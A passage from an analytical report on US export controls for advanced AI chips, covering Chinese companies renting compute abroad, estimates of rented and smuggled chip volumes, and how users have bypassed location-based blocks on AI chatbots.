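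Glueck's narrower proposal was reasonable, and it resembles the scheme Egan and Heim had proposed for large customers. Some of his other claims were weaker. He wrote that the rule would shrink the global chip market for American firms by 80 percent, but according to SemiAnalysis figures cited by CSIS, more than three-quarters of AI data-centre capacity was already in the top tier. He also called worries about diversion unfounded, although Patel and colleagues reported that Chinese clouds and marketplaces were offering a meaningful number of smuggled H100s.

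The best-known industry defence of the rule came from the AI developer Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and so had its own interest in the rule. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) warned that any delay would give China time to smuggle chips through third countries. Anthropic also disputed the claim that the rule would hand the market to Huawei, arguing that Chinese chipmakers still had serious production problems and that their products needed far more electricity. CSIS agreed that China could not fill the gap soon, but thought this might change.

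I think the strongest argument for the cap was about enforcement.

A limit on the number of chips in Malaysia works even if nobody knows who is renting them, whereas a rule about tenants fails if the operator lies about who its tenants are or never asks. But the limit treats a Malaysian hospital and a Chinese tenant alike.

### The pause of May 2025

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the Diffusion Rule, the Commerce Department called the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and said it had told its staff not to enforce it. The Department left formal repeal to a later rule. CSIS had expected the Trump administration to keep the Diffusion Rule and probably expand it. A year after the announcement, GAO, Congress's audit office, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the Diffusion Rule was still legally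 in effect. GAO also found that the announcement was itself a rule, which the Department had to submit to Congress.

The US government went back to negotiating with individual governments instead of setting country caps. According to ORF America's *Trump’s Reversal on AI Diffusion Controls Raises New Questions*, the United Arab Emirates made a preliminary commitment to buy 500,000 Nvidia chips a year through 2027. One year's purchases would be about ten times the number of H100s in the Diffusion Rule's three-year allocation. Any limits that the Gulf deals placed on Chinese access were not public.

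BIS published two documents on the day of the announcement. The first was a policy statement, which BIS (2025) described as an update to its earlier advisory opinions, on when AI training for companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country might need a licence. It covered supplying chips to a cloud provider that will do such training, transferring chips that a provider already has, and any support from a US person. A licence was necessary only if the party knew that the model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, so an ordinary commercial chatbot did not require one. BIS added that it might blacklist foreign companies for training models that could support such uses, even if they had broken no rule.

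The second document listed warning signs for companies that sell or ship chips. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) told them to be suspicious of a customer that:

- had never received advanced chips before October 2022
- gave a home address for an order too large for personal use
- would not disclose where its ultimate parent had its headquarters
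- wanted chips for a data centre without enough power or cooling to run them
- rented out computing power and could not confirm that its users were not headquartered in China

To satisfy a careful supplier on the last point, a data-centre operator would have to ask its tenants who owned them. BIS also recommended visits to data centres and closer scrutiny of those that could run more than 10 megawatts of AI servers, enough for very roughly 7,000 H100s.

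The policy statement did not cover commercial training for Chinese companies, but the guidance suggested that suppliers get a signed assurance from each cloud provider that it was not giving Chinese companies access to advanced chips for any training. The Malaysian operator would not have needed a licence to rent chips to the Shanghai company for training, but it could not honestly have done so if it had signed such an assurance for its supplier. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) says in its full title that the new guidance increased the risk for AI-related exports.

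### H200s for China, with conditions on remote users

On 15 January 2026 BIS relaxed its policy on exporting some advanced chips from the United States to China itself and to Macau. It now reviews each application on its merits instead of presuming refusal. The rule (Federal Register, 2026) applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, including Nvidia's H200 and the older H100.

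The exporter has to show that the sale will not delay American orders, and that it will send China and Macau no more than half as much computing power in that product as it has shipped to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of every shipment. The buyer must have procedures to keep military users and blacklisted companies from using the chips remotely. The exporter must give BIS a list of intended cloud customers located in, or ultimately owned from, China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. A buyer that rents out the chips must also agree not to pass models trained on them to undisclosed users without permission.

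BIS had already limited remote use by placing conditions on hardware in its old licence exception for powerful computers. It is less clear whether BIS can check what happens inside a Chinese data centre.

The rule kept the presumption of refusal for Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. As a result, the Shanghai company was more likely to get a licence for H100s in Shanghai than its Singapore subsidiary was for the same chips in Malaysia. This seems to make more sense as a way to let BIS count Chinese purchases than as a way to keep chips where American officials can inspect them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) described mixed signals, with Washington reopening chip sales to China while Congress considered limits on remote access.

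The administration also drafted its own worldwide permit system. According to Tom's Hardware, installations of up to 1,000 GB300s, equal to about 3,800 H100s, would have had a fairly easy review, while clusters of more than 200,000 GB300s could have required commitments from the host government, even in Britain or France. A data centre with the Shanghai company's 1,000 H100s would have qualified for the easier review. Unlike the Diffusion Rule, the draft set requirements mainly by the size of the installation. The administration withdrew it in March 2026.

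### Could a Chinese subsidiary buy chips in Malaysia?

The pause had opened a possible loophole in the 2023 headquarters test. BIS had originally put the test in the end-user section of its regulations, but the Diffusion Rule moved the part covering the most powerful chips, such as the H100, into the new worldwide licence requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing that requirement in Malaysia and similar countries, a Chinese company's subsidiary there could argue that the headquarters test no longer applied to those chips. The test for less powerful chips had not moved, so on this reading the subsidiary needed a licence for the weaker chips but not for the H100.

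BIS is very unlikely to have intended that. Its January 2026 rule included a presumption that licences would be refused, which suggests that buyers still needed them. Companies kept asking, and on 31 May 2026 BIS answered that the headquarters test still applied to the most powerful chips everywhere outside the United States. Its promise not to enforce the Diffusion Rule covered only buyers without a headquarters or ultimate parent in an embargoed country or Macau. BIS did not say whether anyone had bought chips in the belief that no licence was needed.

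If they had, the answer could have caused trouble for data centres already running. US export rules bar a company from going ahead with a transaction involving controlled goods if it knows a violation has occurred, and BIS had just made such violations easier to recognise. BIS therefore said that "bona fide operators" that otherwise followed the rules did not have to stop using, storing, servicing or disposing of their chips because of the guidance.

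The allowance does not permit new purchases, excuse the company that sold the chips, or protect an operator that has broken another rule, and it lasts only "until further notice". BIS did not define "bona fide", but the term presumably covers an operator that bought its chips openly after taking legal advice and excludes one that hid its Chinese parent from the seller.

### Buying and renting under the successive rules

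The rules for the Shanghai company depended on whether it imported the chips, had its Singapore subsidiary buy them for use in Malaysia, or had the subsidiary rent them in Malaysia. The table assumes 1,000 H100s used for a commercial model, with no military or blacklisted users.

| Period or rule | Import into Shanghai | Buy for Malaysia | Rent in Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|
| From November 2023 | Licence needed, refusal likely | Licence needed, refusal likely | No licence |
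| Diffusion Rule, if enforced | Licence needed, refusal likely | Licence needed, refusal likely | No licence at this size |
| After the May 2025 pause | Licence needed, refusal likely | Licence needed, though some companies doubted it | No licence |
| From January 2026 | Licence needed, decided case by case | Licence needed, refusal likely | No licence |
| After the May 2026 guidance | Licence needed, decided case by case | Licence need confirmed, refusal likely | No licence |

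The pause mattered more to the Malaysian operator than to its tenant. Because the operator had no Chinese parent and faced no enforced cap, it could buy as many chips as it could afford and rent them all to Chinese companies. A tenant that rents every chip in a building for five years gets most of the benefit of owning them, since the chips will probably be out of date when the lease ends.

The May 2026 guidance still left room for argument, because the headquarters test covers chips that are "for" a company with a Chinese parent. If a Malaysian operator orders 1,000 H100s only after a Chinese tenant has signed a contract for all of them, it is unclear whether the chips are for the operator or the tenant.

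## How much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad

Since 2025, cloud companies with data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Norway have rented thousands of advanced American chips to Chinese companies. Reporters have traced some of the deals in detail, but no public source gives a reliable total.

Researchers measure rented computing power in H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's peak speed in 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100, so a B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, counts as about 2.5.

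### Five rentals

ByteDance, which was already renting from Oracle inside the United States in 2024, has leased H100 servers in Malaysia from Aolani Cloud since February 2025, according to *ByteDance's $2.5 billion Malaysia play exposes the limits of AI export controls* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported a much larger deal in March 2026. According to Trivium China's summary of that report, *ByteDance taps cloud loophole to access Nvidia chips* (2026), ByteDance was assembling more than $2.5 billion worth of Blackwell systems through Aolani, a Singaporean provider, for its own research and for customers around the world. The trade site w.media reports the size of the deal as 36,000 B200 chips in Malaysia.

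A smaller ByteDance deal closely resembles the Shanghai company's arrangement described earlier. A Singapore company called Spring rented 2,304 B200s in Norway from Nscale, a British cloud company. Dina (2026), in *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO*, found the contract in a $105 million loan agreement that Nscale filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Neither the loan agreement nor Nscale's prospectus mentions ByteDance. Financial Times reporters identified Spring as a ByteDance subsidiary and found that it provided nearly three-quarters of Nscale's 2025 sales.

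The Carnegie Endowment describes two more cases. INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train AI for finance and science. Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips.

Tencent's biggest known deal came later. According to *Tencent leases 100,000 Oracle AI chips abroad in a $7bn deal* (Dina, 2026), Tencent leased about 100,000 advanced chips for five years in several of Oracle's data centres in South-East Asia, paying about 30 percent upfront. The price is roughly $1.60 per chip-hour. The details Dina gives from the Financial Times, which broke the story, do not include the type of chip, so the deal could provide 100,000 H100-equivalents or 250,000.

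| Renter | Operator | Servers | Chips | H100-equivalents | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Aolani Cloud, Singapore | Malaysia | 36,000 B200s | 90,000 | w.media |
| ByteDance, through Spring | Nscale, Britain | Norway | 2,304 B200s | 5,800 | Dina |
| INF Tech | Not named | Indonesia | About 2,300 Blackwells | 5,800 | Carnegie Endowment |
| Tencent | Japanese provider | Not stated | 15,000 B200s | 37,500 | Carnegie Endowment |
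| Tencent | Oracle, United States | South-East Asia | About 100,000, type not stated | 100,000 to 250,000 | Dina |

All three companies renting these chips are Chinese, and the export rules of the time would have stopped them and their subsidiaries from buying the chips without a licence. They could rent because US law restricted the chips based on where they went and who bought them. For Aolani, Nscale and the operator in Indonesia, this meant where the servers were and who owned the operator. The Japanese deal also relied on a provider from outside China holding the chips. Oracle did not need a foreign site, since Tencent could lawfully have rented the same chips in Virginia. US export law also did not require ByteDance to use a Singapore subsidiary for the Norwegian deal.

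The accounts treat these rentals as lawful at the time. ByteDance was not on the Entity List, and Carnegie Endowment says such arrangements are neither "clandestine" nor "illicit". BIS has since made claims about earlier data centres that lawyers at Morrison Foerster consider contestable. According to the Chinese magazine Caijing, in an article carried by 华尔街见闻, *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, a rental would be unlawful if a blacklisted company rented restricted capacity without a licence, if a tenant hid its owner behind a shell company and gave the provider false papers, or if someone moved the chips to China.

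### Megaspeed and the chips Nvidia did not find

*US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that BIS's enforcement staff began compiling two lists of countries in late July 2026. One was for countries where smugglers obtained chips for China, and the other was for countries where Chinese companies used chips remotely, which was then legal. The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, shows why it can be hard to decide which list a data centre belongs on.

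Megaspeed started in 2023 and became Nvidia's largest customer in South-East Asia, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, citing Bloomberg figures. Nvidia catalogued servers at Megaspeed's sites containing the equivalent of about 86,000 chips. The difference is about 50,000 chips, or 111,000 H100-equivalents if, as Epoch AI assumes, most were B200s.

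Some or all of the missing chips are suspected to have gone to China, but the gap alone doesn't show this. Chips could be in a warehouse or on their way to another site, and if Nvidia made its count before the last shipments arrived, those shipments would explain part of the gap. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China. Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder, but that link does not establish that the chips were Megaspeed's.

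A company that rents out computing power has a legitimate reason to order 100,000 chips, and a smuggler could claim the same reason. The supplier can't tell them apart from the purchase order. Someone has to count the machines regularly after delivery, because an operator can rent out a server for a year and then sell it.

### Two estimates of the total

King (2026), in the Substrate newsletter post *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, tried to set limits on the total. For the upper limit, King started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to the end of 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that don't run clouds left about 16 million. Removing the chips that leading American AI developers use left about 11 million. After sorting through Nvidia's smaller customers, King arrived at 9 million that anyone could rent.

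Chinese companies would have to rent every one of those chips to reach that figure, leaving none for other customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* notes that large clouds rent out only part of what they own, so even 9 million may be too high as a maximum.

King's lower limit of about 670,000 H100-equivalents is the sum of the deals that journalists had reported. King thinks the real figure is probably close to this if the reports are accurate. That seems doubtful, because it assumes that journalists found nearly every deal, and the Norwegian deal became public only because Nscale wanted to sell shares. Reports can also overstate the total by including clusters that are still unfinished, but undiscovered deals are probably the bigger problem.

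ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis from a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, tries to allow for them. Its author, Aqib Zakaria, used a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a value for each uncertain quantity from a plausible range, adds them up, and repeats this many times. The inputs were:

- clusters that serve Chinese companies in South-East Asia, above all one that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore
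- capacity in American, European and other Asian data centres, which Zakaria judged from tender documents and news reports
- a multiplier for rentals that nobody has discovered

The median result was 1,026,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Among the individual projects, the ByteDance cluster in Johor is the largest source of uncertainty, and the multiplier is mostly a guess. The simulation shows how these guesses combine, but more runs would not make them more accurate.

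The detailed record is incomplete. Excluding Tencent's lease from Oracle, which became public months after King's post, the deals in the table add up to about 139,000 H100-equivalents, a fifth of King's 670,000. Much of either estimate must therefore come from clusters with less certain chip counts.

Both estimates are also dated. Besides the Oracle lease, Nscale now has about $3 billion of leasing deals with Chinese companies, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026). These include 6,000 Nvidia GB300s for Tencent in Indonesia. EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026) adds that the deals are at different stages and that ByteDance's capacity is in Iceland and Norway. Three people told Reuters that Chinese companies were trying to reserve more capacity abroad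 in November 2026 because they expected tighter American rules, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026).

### Does renting add 37 percent or 80 percent?

King writes that renting could already be increasing China's computing power by over 60 percent, and that ChinaTalk's figure of about 1 million rented H100-equivalents would mean an increase of at least 80 percent. These percentages depend on how much computing power China is assumed to own. Dividing 670,000 rented H100-equivalents by 0.6 puts that amount at about 1.1 million, and dividing 1 million by 0.8 puts it at 1.25 million.

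ChinaTalk's own count is considerably higher, at about 1.8 million H100-equivalents. China bought 460,000 of these legally, Chinese companies made 904,000 and smugglers brought in 452,000. King probably left out the smuggled chips. Epoch AI describes nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents as roughly a quarter of China's legal and domestic supply, which puts that supply at about 1.2 million, close to the total that King's percentages imply.

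| What counts as China's own stock | Size | Increase from renting 670,000 | Increase from renting 1,026,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Chinese-made chips, as implied by Epoch AI | About 1.2 million | 56% | 86% |
| Legal imports and Chinese-made chips, ChinaTalk | 1.36 million | 49% | 75% |
| The same plus smuggled chips, ChinaTalk | 1.82 million | 37% | 56% |

The last row better shows how much computing power renting adds in practice, since a smuggled chip can run a model just as well as a legal one. The first two rows are more useful for judging how much renting undermines a policy that otherwise works as intended.

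ChinaTalk's often-quoted total of 2.8 million already includes the rented chips, so adding rentals to it counts them twice. The total combines 1.82 million in China and 1.03 million abroad. Replacing the 1.03 million with King's 670,000 would make the total about 2.5 million. ChinaTalk's later *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* gives a range of 2.5 to 2.8 million because ChinaTalk had made a second estimate by another method.

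That second estimate comes from the demand-side part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, in which Nick Corvino calculated how many chips China's AI workloads need. Serving users takes the equivalent of about 237,000 H100s running continuously. Chips that serve users are busy perhaps 55 percent of the time, so China needs about 431,000 of them. Training takes another 128,000, for a total of roughly 558,000. Corvino then assumed that only 20 percent of all China's chips are in use at any moment, which raises the total to 2.8 million.

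The two methods agree almost exactly, which ChinaTalk finds somewhat encouraging. But the agreement is weak evidence, because Corvino's estimate depends heavily on the share of chips in use. Corvino uses 20 percent, but the estimate would be 1.9 million at 30 percent and 5.6 million at 10 percent. Corvino also describes the 20 percent as a share of every chip China has ever purchased. If so, the estimate should exclude rented chips and match the 1.8 million chips in China, but it is a million higher.

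A newer estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put rented chips at about 24 percent of China's AI computing power in October 2026 and smuggled ones at about 22 percent, according to 정 (2026), in *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상*. If trends from before the new US rule had continued, rented capacity would have grown from 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later, and China's total from 4.6 million to 8.8 million, raising the rented share to almost a third. The 2.8 million covers only rented capacity and is unrelated to ChinaTalk's total.

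### Rented chips and smuggled chips

Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, almost the same as King's figure for rentals. The similarity is a coincidence, since Epoch AI counts chips that people physically moved into China in breach of US export controls and excludes chips abroad that Chinese customers use over the internet. The US government cannot remotely disable smuggled chips, whereas a provider can end a rental.

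Epoch AI estimated its figure in two ways. The first began by adding up public allegations about chips that had left the legitimate supply chain, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up nearly 90 percent of this total: Megaspeed's missing chips, and servers worth $2.5 billion that employees of the manufacturer Supermicro allegedly diverted. Epoch AI lowered the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then raised it by assuming that investigators detect perhaps a quarter of what smugglers move. The resulting median estimate was about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

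Epoch AI based its second estimate on the black market inside China. It multiplied the likely number of sellers by the volume each might handle, allowed for buyers who arrange their own smuggling, and got about 700,000. Combining the two estimates produced the median of 660,000, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

This range overlaps so much with the estimates for renting that nobody can say with confidence whether more chips are smuggled or rented. The two totals could also include some of the same chips. If Megaspeed rented a server to a Chinese customer in Malaysia and later sent it to China, a researcher working from old reports could count it as both rented and smuggled.

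Epoch AI's 660,000 is higher than ChinaTalk's 452,000, but its implied figure for legal and domestic chips is lower. So both put the stock inside China at 1.8 to 1.9 million, and they disagree mainly about how the chips got there.

### Training or serving, and for whom?

An H100-equivalent measures what a chip could do at full speed, not whether a company uses it to train a new model or to answer users' questions. It is a better measure for training than for answering questions. ChinaTalk gives the example of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, which counts as only about 0.15 of an H100 but may serve users better than an H100 because it has so much memory bandwidth.

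The delay in sending signals over long distances almost certainly does not prevent Chinese companies from using capacity rented abroad for large-scale training, because the chips in a training run exchange data mainly with one another, inside the data centre. Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in South-East Asia. Zakaria thought the delay probably did rule out such training, but a reader of the article suggested, more plausibly, that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad were a more serious obstacle.

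People in the data-centre industry told Caijing that many Chinese companies "train abroad, serve at home", renting the best chips overseas for training and then running the finished models on weaker chips in China. But Aolani's chips are also meant to serve ByteDance's customers outside China, and Tencent's executives said the company would use new computing capacity first to train larger models and later to run them. The same chips can switch between training and running models overnight, so even a perfect count of rentals on a given day would not show how much training they support.

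Tencent might also rent out some of its capacity through its own cloud. Oracle would then know that Tencent was its customer, but not necessarily who was using the machines. Counting contracts by where the tenant is headquartered can miss an American or Indonesian customer of a Chinese cloud, or a Chinese customer of a reseller in Singapore.

ChinaTalk asked the four largest American clouds what share of their computing power served companies headquartered in China, and none answered. Zakaria concluded that better figures would require something like the customer identification rule that BIS proposed in 2024, along with a way to make Nvidia disclose who uses its chips in foreign-owned clouds. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) notes that BIS gave no figure for the computing power involved when it announced its remote access rule in November 2026.

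In early November, Nvidia asked its overseas cloud partners to keep at least 51 percent of their use non-Chinese, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). A partner can only comply if it knows who its customers are, so Nvidia may have learned more about Chinese rentals than it has published.

### What Malaysia and Singapore gain

Malaysia has attracted more than $34 billion of data-centre investment from companies including Alibaba and Tencent of China, as well as Google, Amazon and Microsoft, according to ISEAS's *Behind Malaysia's Data Centre Boom*. Caijing reports that contracted capacity in Johor rose from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2,300 megawatts. At roughly 7,000 H100 chips per 10 megawatts, that could power 1.6 million H100s, though some of the capacity may not exist yet and much of it serves ordinary cloud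 computing.

Cheap energy and access to advanced chips draw Chinese companies to Malaysia, according to The Star's *How Malaysia’s data centres became the engine powering China’s AI ambitions* (2025). The government has encouraged them with tax breaks and faster approvals. Fortune (2025) reports that the national electricity company runs a programme that aims to connect a data centre to the grid within 12 months instead of more than three years.

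The benefits for Malaysians are less certain. 9DASHLINE's *Malaysia's gamble* argues that many of the jobs are temporary construction work or basic maintenance, while foreigners fill the engineering posts. Data centres also use a lot of water, and authorities in Johor and Selangor have slowed approvals because of shortages. The states that rejected some projects over water had no similar reason to ask who would use the chips in the rest.

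Singapore has less room for data centres, and temporarily banned new ones because they strained its resources. It still benefits from the contracts, since Aolani, Megaspeed and ByteDance's subsidiary Spring are all Singapore companies. Caijing reports that about 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue comes from sales billed to Singapore, although more than 99 percent of the chips go elsewhere. A sale billed there is therefore poor evidence of where a chip is, and is not by itself evidence of smuggling.

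Singapore and Malaysia have both acted against diversion. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to server suppliers about who would use the equipment. The servers had gone on to Malaysia. Ministers said Singapore had no duty to enforce another country's unilateral export controls, but would not condone companies using Singapore to get around them. In July 2025, Malaysia began requiring a permit to export or trans-ship advanced American AI chips.

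Malaysia requires a permit when a chip leaves or passes through the country, but not when a chip stays in Johor and a company in Shanghai rents it. Malaysia can therefore cooperate against smuggling with little harm to its data-centre industry, which may even gain some business if smuggling becomes harder. Restricting these rentals would mean turning away customers, many of whom, according to the Carnegie Endowment, have reserved capacity for five to seven years.

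An article for Pacific Forum, a foreign-policy institute in Hawaii, argues that Washington should treat Malaysia as more than a smuggling risk. It calls Malaysia a "compute neutral" whose choices could decide whether the controls work. Malaysia has benefited from neutrality because it could buy American chips and rent them to Chinese companies, but this depends on a supply of chips that Washington can cut off. One day after the US rule of November 2026 took effect, a developer from the United Arab Emirates that reportedly supplied computing power to Alibaba cancelled a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia.

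## 2023 to 2026: users who hide their location, and a rule based on nationality

A Chinese company that rents chips abroad has to sign a contract with a data centre, but someone who only wants to use a finished model needs just an account and a web browser. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, Russia and some other countries, and for years they enforced this mostly by estimating each user's location. Many users got round the restriction by hiding their location. In September 2025 Anthropic also began to exclude customers based on who owned them. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep two models from foreign nationals anywhere in the world. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone.

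### How a provider decides where a user is

A provider can look up the likely country of a user's network address in a database. It may also know which country issued the customer's payment card, the country code of their telephone number and, for a business customer, its registered address. These facts can point to different countries. For example, an engineer in Shanghai who once studied in Singapore may still have a Singapore bank card and telephone number. Only the network address normally changes when the person travels, so rules about user location depend heavily on it. *Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024) reports that early versions of ChatGPT required both a network address and a telephone number in a permitted country.

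IP geolocation is fairly good at identifying countries and much worse at identifying cities. Poese, Uhlig, Kaafar and colleagues (2011) found roughly this in *IP Geolocation Databases: Unreliable?*, which compared several databases with a large European internet provider's own records. Network equipment is harder to locate than home connections. In *A Look at Router Geolocation in Public and Commercial Databases*, Gharaibeh, Shah, Huffaker and colleagues (2017) found that databases were unreliable when tested on 16,586 router addresses with known locations.

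Even a small error rate affects many people when a product is popular. MaxMind, which sells one of the best-known databases for locating IP addresses, has claimed to identify the right country 99.8 percent of the time. At that rate, a chatbot with 200 million users would place 400,000 of them in the wrong country.

When a user connects through a relay, even a perfect location database gives only the relay's location, and the relay may not be where its operator says it is. In *How to Catch when Proxies Lie* (2018), Weinberg, Cho, Christin and colleagues estimated the locations of 2,269 commercial relays by timing their replies. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond and has to travel there and back, so a relay that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A third of the relays were definitely not in the country their operators advertised,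 and another third might not have been. The commonly used databases tended to list the locations the operators advertised.

A provider can refuse connections from known relays, but its list will be incomplete, and it will also turn away people who use a VPN for work or privacy.

### Italy's block of ChatGPT in 2023

On 31 March 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, because it saw no legal basis for collecting so much data to train ChatGPT. OpenAI closed ChatGPT to users in Italy until 28 April. The closure let economists compare Italy with its neighbours, which kept access.

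Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied more than 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They reported that Italian developers' output fell by about 50 percent in the first two working days and then recovered. That figure counts only releases of finished versions of programs, which are rare. Developers who listed an organisation on their profile made a release on about 2.4 percent of days, and the block lowered this by 1.2 percentage points. Their output did not change significantly on broader measures, and developers who listed no organisation had no significant change on any measure.

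A year later, a larger study by the same economists replaced this result. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) used data on over 36,000 developers, added Spain to the comparison, and covered the four working days before the block and the four after it. It estimated the block's effect using difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the other countries from the change in Italy. If the share of developers active on a given day had risen by 3 percentage points in Italy and 2 elsewhere, the estimated effect would be 1 percentage point.

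The actual estimate was an increase of 0.6 percentage points from a base of about 23 percent, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Less experienced developers, those with accounts created in 2017 or later, became about 2 points more likely to be active, and project owners accepted more of their suggested changes. Experienced developers seem to have resolved slightly fewer reported problems. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing beginners down, though they could not rule out that it had simply distracted them. The increase in accepted changes is the most convincing of these results after a correction for the number of outcomes they tested.

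Another analysis of the same block, in *Beyond Code* (2025), found that productivity fell by 8.7 percent in the first week. The three analyses found a halving of one kind of output, no overall change, and a moderate fall. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the samples and measures differed, but they are a poor basis for estimating what a block costs an economy.

The evidence that Italians looked for ways round the block is more consistent. Kreitmeir and Raschky used data from other EU countries to predict what would have happened in Italy without it. On Google's relative index of search interest, Italian searches about VPNs were 52 points above the prediction on the first working day and averaged 21 points above it over the week. The number of Italians using unlisted entry points to Tor, a network that hides a user's address by passing traffic through several relays, also rose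 by about 9 percent, while ordinary Tor use hardly changed.

The extra searches faded within days. Kreitmeir and Raschky think people had found what they needed, but some may have given up. Neither of their data sets shows who reached ChatGPT, and the GitHub data don't show who had used it before the block. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on OpenAI's technology, also remained available throughout. The results therefore cover a few days of an incomplete block on one product, among people who are probably better than most at bypassing it.

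### ChatGPT in countries where OpenAI does not offer it

Bao and colleagues studied whether scientists in China, Russia and other countries without legal access to ChatGPT used it less than scientists elsewhere. The restriction had been in place since ChatGPT's launch.

The researchers could not see anyone's account, so they looked for signs of ChatGPT use in the abstracts of preprints, papers posted online before a journal publishes them. Early versions of ChatGPT overused words such as "delve" and "intricate". The researchers had ChatGPT polish thousands of abstracts written before its release, then trained a classifier to tell the polished versions from the originals. They applied the classifier to preprints in biology, medicine, computing and related fields.

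By August 2023 the classifier flagged about 22 percent of preprints from China and 11 percent of those from countries with access. Over the whole period to March 2024, after adjustment for month and subject, the rate of use was higher in preprints whose authors all lacked legal access. The difference was 7.9 percentage points in biology and medicine, and 2.2 points in the collection dominated by computing, mathematics and physics. Chinese companies opened their own chatbots to the general public only at the end of August 2023, so these chatbots probably don't explain how the gap began.

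There was no significant difference in the first ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch, when it had no major public rival. Bao and colleagues count this as evidence that the restriction did little, but the evidence is weak because few scientists anywhere were using ChatGPT yet, so there was little use for a restriction to reduce. In the biology and medicine data, the baseline rate for those weeks was about 2.6 percent, barely above the roughly 2 percent that the classifier had wrongly flagged before ChatGPT existed.

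The later results show that the restriction did not make ChatGPT rare in Chinese science, but not how much Chinese scientists would have used it without the restriction. Scientists who write in a foreign language also have more reason to use it than most. To allow for this, Bao and colleagues compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language. Use was again higher by 2.2 points in the countries without access. This helps, but Chinese and South Korean scientists may still differ in how much they need to publish in English.

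The measure also doesn't show how often people used ChatGPT. An abstract counts the same whether its author used ChatGPT once, on a colleague's account, or every day, so a restriction that prevented most everyday use might leave the figures unchanged. Bao and colleagues mention a market in accounts, telephone numbers and relays that grew up soon after ChatGPT's launch, which would have made occasional access easy. This study and those on Italy cover roughly ChatGPT's first year. None of them covers the period after July 2024, when OpenAI tightened its blocking because it kept detecting traffic from China.

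### A website that blocked Britain

Companies also use location blocks to avoid a law. Civitai, an American website for sharing and using image-generating models, blocked British users late on 24 July 2025, the day before Britain's Online Safety Act began requiring websites to protect children from harmful material. Civitai said it could not manage the cost and legal risk of complying. A breach can lead to a fine of up to £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

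The Act can cover a foreign website that has a significant number of British users, targets the British market or, in some cases, poses a serious risk to people in Britain. Blocking British IP addresses removes most of those users and makes it hard to argue that the website targets Britain, but some British users will still get in. Proton, which sells VPNs, reported that hourly sign-ups in Britain rose by more than 1,400 percent when the new duties began, although most of those people were probably avoiding age checks on other websites.

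Civitai can tolerate some British users getting past its block, since it only needs to keep their number low and show that it tried to exclude them. A government that wants to keep a dangerous capability from a foreign intelligence service has to stop every attempt, because that service needs only one working account.

### From the user's address to the customer's owner

Until September 2025, a Shanghai company's Singapore subsidiary could sign up for Anthropic's services as a business in a supported country. Anthropic then barred any company more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions such as China, wherever the customer operated. It argued that such companies could face legal pressure to share data with their home governments and might use its models to help build competing ones. An executive told the Financial Times that the change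 would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

Anthropic's rule resembles the headquarters test in the US chip rules, although a private company adopted it by changing its terms of service. A start-up whose founders moved their real head office from Beijing to Singapore might fall outside the rule, because it depends on where the parent companies are, not on the founders' citizenship.

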